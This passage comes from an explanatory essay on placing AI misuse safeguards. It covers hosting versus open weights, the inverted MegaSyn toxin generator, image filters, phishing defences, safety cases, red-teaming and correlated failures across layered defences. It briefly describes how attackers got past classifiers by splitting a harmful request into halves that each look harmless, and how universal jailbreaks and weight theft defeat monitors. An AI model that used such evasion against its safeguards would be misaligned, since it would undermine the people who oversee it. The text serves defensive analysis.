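- keep the model back if it is higher.

The exact thresholds apply only to the example. The first would be higher, for instance, if many attackers couldn't run such a large model themselves.

A model-level safeguard can be a poor choice for a hosted model but the best one available for a published model. Filtering the training data might stop 50% of misuse and prevent 3% of legitimate use. For a hosted model with a harm of 50, the net gain is 24.97, far less than the output filter's. Once someone has downloaded the model, however, the output filter may do nothing, while an attacker has to retrain the model to undo the data filtering.

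Uncertainty also favours hosting, because a developer can reverse a decision to host. A developer might think the harm is probably 0.05 but see a 10% chance that it is 50. The expected harm is then about 5, which makes hosting better on average, even though the developer would publish the weights if it considered only the likelier figure. If the harm turns out to be 50, the developer can still withdraw the hosted model.

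### Toxins, fake images and phishing

Anderljung and Hazell apply their framework to three kinds of misuse. All three involve the same kind of dual-use technology, but the best place for a safeguard differs for each.

In the toxin case, two researchers used MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises those likely to be poisonous. In 2021, they reversed this penalty as an experiment. Running on an ordinary laptop, the program listed over 40,000 toxins within hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. These were only predictions, and someone would still have to make the molecules to use them as weapons.

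Here, Anderljung and Hazell favour restrictions at the capabilities stage, because a chemical attack could happen almost anywhere and is hard to defend against once it starts. A developer could host such a program and block results above a certain toxicity, with an approval process for scientists who work on antidotes. This would be well targeted, since most people looking for medicines have no use for extremely poisonous molecules. But the two researchers who built the system used public data and software, so others could build their own and avoid the restriction. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that non-AI controls, such as screening by companies that make chemicals to order, probably matter more.

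Filters on requests work badly against harmful images. They block innocent requests, such as one that mentions the breast stroke, and miss indirect ones, such as a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid that looks like blood. Anderljung and Hazell expect these filters to flag more innocent requests than harmful ones. They suggest that developers put invisible watermarks in the images instead, so that social media companies can recognise and label or remove them. Watermarks make safeguards at the harm stage work better and barely affect honest users, though they don't prevent misuse on their own.

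That is a good answer for a fake photograph of a politician, which does harm only if people believe it, but a weaker one for sexual images of a real person. The victim suffers even when everyone knows the image is fake, and a few people may share it privately where no platform will find it. It makes more sense to stop people from generating these images. Anderljung and Hazell agree in the extreme case, writing that apps made specifically to undress people in photographs are among the capabilities that "we simply should prefer not to exist".

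Spear phishing uses messages written for one particular victim, usually in the name of someone the victim trusts. As with other phishing, a model can't reliably refuse to write the text without also refusing ordinary correspondence. Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective safeguards may be in the victim's email system, which can check whether the sender's address imitates one of the victim's contacts. Such a check works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

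Detecting AI-written text is a much worse test for phishing. OpenAI's 2023 detector flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text, so it was only about 2.9 times as likely to flag AI text as human text. Even a perfect detector would flag emails from the many honest people who use AI to write them, and would miss phishing emails that criminals write themselves.

In each case, the best point for a safeguard is when someone can tell harmful use from legitimate use and still has time to act. For toxins, that is before anyone makes the chemical. For political fakes, it is when someone posts the image, and for phishing, it is when the message arrives.

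### Two mistakes about necessary conditions

Two quick arguments about where safeguards belong rest on the distinction between enabling a harm and determining it. The tradeoff shows why both are flawed.

A safeguard can be worth placing on infrastructure that doesn't cause harm itself. Leaving infrastructure alone because it *only enables* harm confuses blame with usefulness, since the formula for net gain has no term for who decided to attack. For example, a DNA manufacturer only enables an attack by a customer who lied to it, but its checks may prevent more harm than any other safeguard.

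Even general cloud hosting, the clearest example of an enabling condition, can merit a light check. In the invented example, a customer check that stopped 1% of misuse and 0.1% of use would have a net gain of 0.499 if the harm were 50. If the harm were 0.05, the check would lose slightly more than it gained, and the cloud company would be right to skip it.

The argument is partly right, because things that merely enable harm tend to be general-purpose and have many honest users. Restricting them therefore tends to block a lot of legitimate use for each attack it prevents. This is a reason to expect low targetedness, but someone still has to estimate it. Asking whether a tool is replaceable, how specifically it shapes the harm, and whether the harm still depends on a free choice can help with that estimate but can't replace it.

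The opposite argument, that we should control something because it is necessary for an attack, is incomplete. Electricity is necessary for every AI-assisted attack, and cutting it off would stop all of them, but it would also stop everything else people do with computers. Necessity only means that removing the thing completely would stop the attack. We also need to know how much removing it would harm everyone else and whether anyone is able to remove it.

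People also call something necessary when it is necessary for only one version of an attack, as Mackie's short circuit was for one way of starting a house fire. A hosted model may be necessary only for an attacker's current plan, which he will change if he loses access.

A restriction can also stop working while the thing it restricts is still necessary, so Toner would rather use restrictions to gain time than rely on them permanently. An identity gate that stops 60% of misuse this year might stop only 10% in three years, so a comparison with a slower but longer-lasting defence should cover the whole period.

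### Arguing that several layers are enough

A developer can usually combine several safeguards. Shah and colleagues plan to do this and to justify the combination with a **safety case**, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

If tests show that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, the developer can base its safety case on that result. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The safeguards Shah and colleagues list are training the model to refuse (or suppressing the capability), monitoring, restricting access, securing the weights, and strengthening society's defences.

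A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tests the argument. It picks an assumption, such as that a classifier will notice questions about a certain stage of weapon-making, and looks for cases where the assumption fails. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the red team can, so Shah and colleagues would tell the red team exactly how the safeguards work or make the safeguards easier to beat for the test. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same things.

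Red-teaming shows how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet have a good way to turn this into an estimate of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a method based on time. If an attacker needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, an unprotected model gets him there in *r* ÷ *Q* days. The red team's results give an estimate of *E*(*r*), the extra time he would need to evade the safeguards. He therefore has the same chance of success after

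*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

In a hypothetical example, an amateur needs 100 answers and can use five a day, which takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 80. If half of all would-be attackers would spend 20 days on the project and a tenth would spend 80, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 100 answers by four-fifths, even though every safeguard can be evaded.

The method can also compare safeguards in different places. Better hospitals reduce the harm from a successful attack, and DNA screening reduces the chance of success whether or not the attacker uses AI, so the same calculation can include both of them and a filter.

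Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if someone found a universal jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards at once. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to do the work, so a developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be quick enough. These numbers come from what they call a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The method suits slow projects much better than attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, because a one-month response to those would be far too slow.

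### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

The usual argument for several layers of safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, together they should miss only 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses this example before examining how AI safety methods might fail together. But the calculation works only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

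Attackers' skills alone can make this false. Take 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are by experts. Each safeguard misses 82% of the experts' attacks and 2% of the amateurs', which comes to 100 attacks, or 10% of the total. Even if the safeguards are independent for each group separately, the combined results are much worse than multiplication predicts:

| Number of safeguards | Attacks that get through, by multiplying 10% | Attacks that actually get through |
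|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 68 |
| Three | 1 | 55 |

Experts carry out nearly all the remaining attacks, and another safeguard of the same kind stops few of these attacks. Experts may also be the attackers who would do the most damage.

Some evidence suggests that AI safeguards behave this way. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks on one open-weight model. All fifteen measurable pairs of defences tended to fail together, and most of this correlation disappeared once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty. Some attacks therefore seem to have been harder for every defence. The test covered only single-message jailbreaks, so its results may not apply to agents.

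Safeguards can also share a flaw because they have similar origins. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, people independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports substantial shared failures when the experiment was repeated with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. A developer that uses one model to answer questions, a copy of it to filter the answers and another copy to review the accounts should expect all three to share failures too.

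Shah and colleagues say that combining methods for detecting misuse helps because the methods have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes". They note that the research they discuss on one such combination hasn't measured how much it helps.

*CivicShield* (2026), which proposes layered defences for government chatbots, suggests a rule of thumb for adjusting the multiplied figure:

adjusted failure rate = (multiplied rate)^(1 − ρ) × (rate of the worst layer)^ρ

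Here ρ is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and ρ is 0.5, 1% of attacks get past all three, ten times the rate found by multiplying the three miss rates. But ρ is hard to know. In the example with the experts, it would be about 0.87, so a designer who guessed 0.5 would expect 10 attacks in 1,000 to succeed when 55 actually would.

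These errors can reverse a decision about release. In the example of the filter and the identity gate, suppose the harm is 15. If the two safeguards fail independently, together they stop 96% of misuse and reduce legitimate use by about 6%, for a gain of 14.34, slightly more than the 14 gained by withdrawing the model. But if every attacker who can beat the filter can also pass the gate, together they stop only 90% of misuse. The gain falls to 13.44, and the developer should withdraw the model.

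Making safeguards less alike can make shared failures rarer. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* proposes using monitors with different base models and different training examples, and showing some of them only the question or only the answer. But monitors that see only part of an exchange can miss harm that is visible only in the whole. Attackers beat Anthropic's first classifiers by splitting a request so that neither half looked harmful. These monitors therefore work better alongside one that sees the whole exchange than in place of it.

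Putting safeguards in different places can help more. Assume that the filter and the gate are independent in normal times and together miss 4% of misuse, but that there is a 5% chance of someone stealing the weights and publishing them, which would make both useless. The average share of misuse that gets through is then

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 100% = 8.8%

The developer could add another independent filter to its servers that catches 90% of what the others miss. The thief would escape it too, so the total would fall only to about 5.4%. A later check, such as DNA screening, would reduce the total to about 2.6% even if it caught only 70% of attempts, because attackers would have to pass it whether or not they had the stolen weights.
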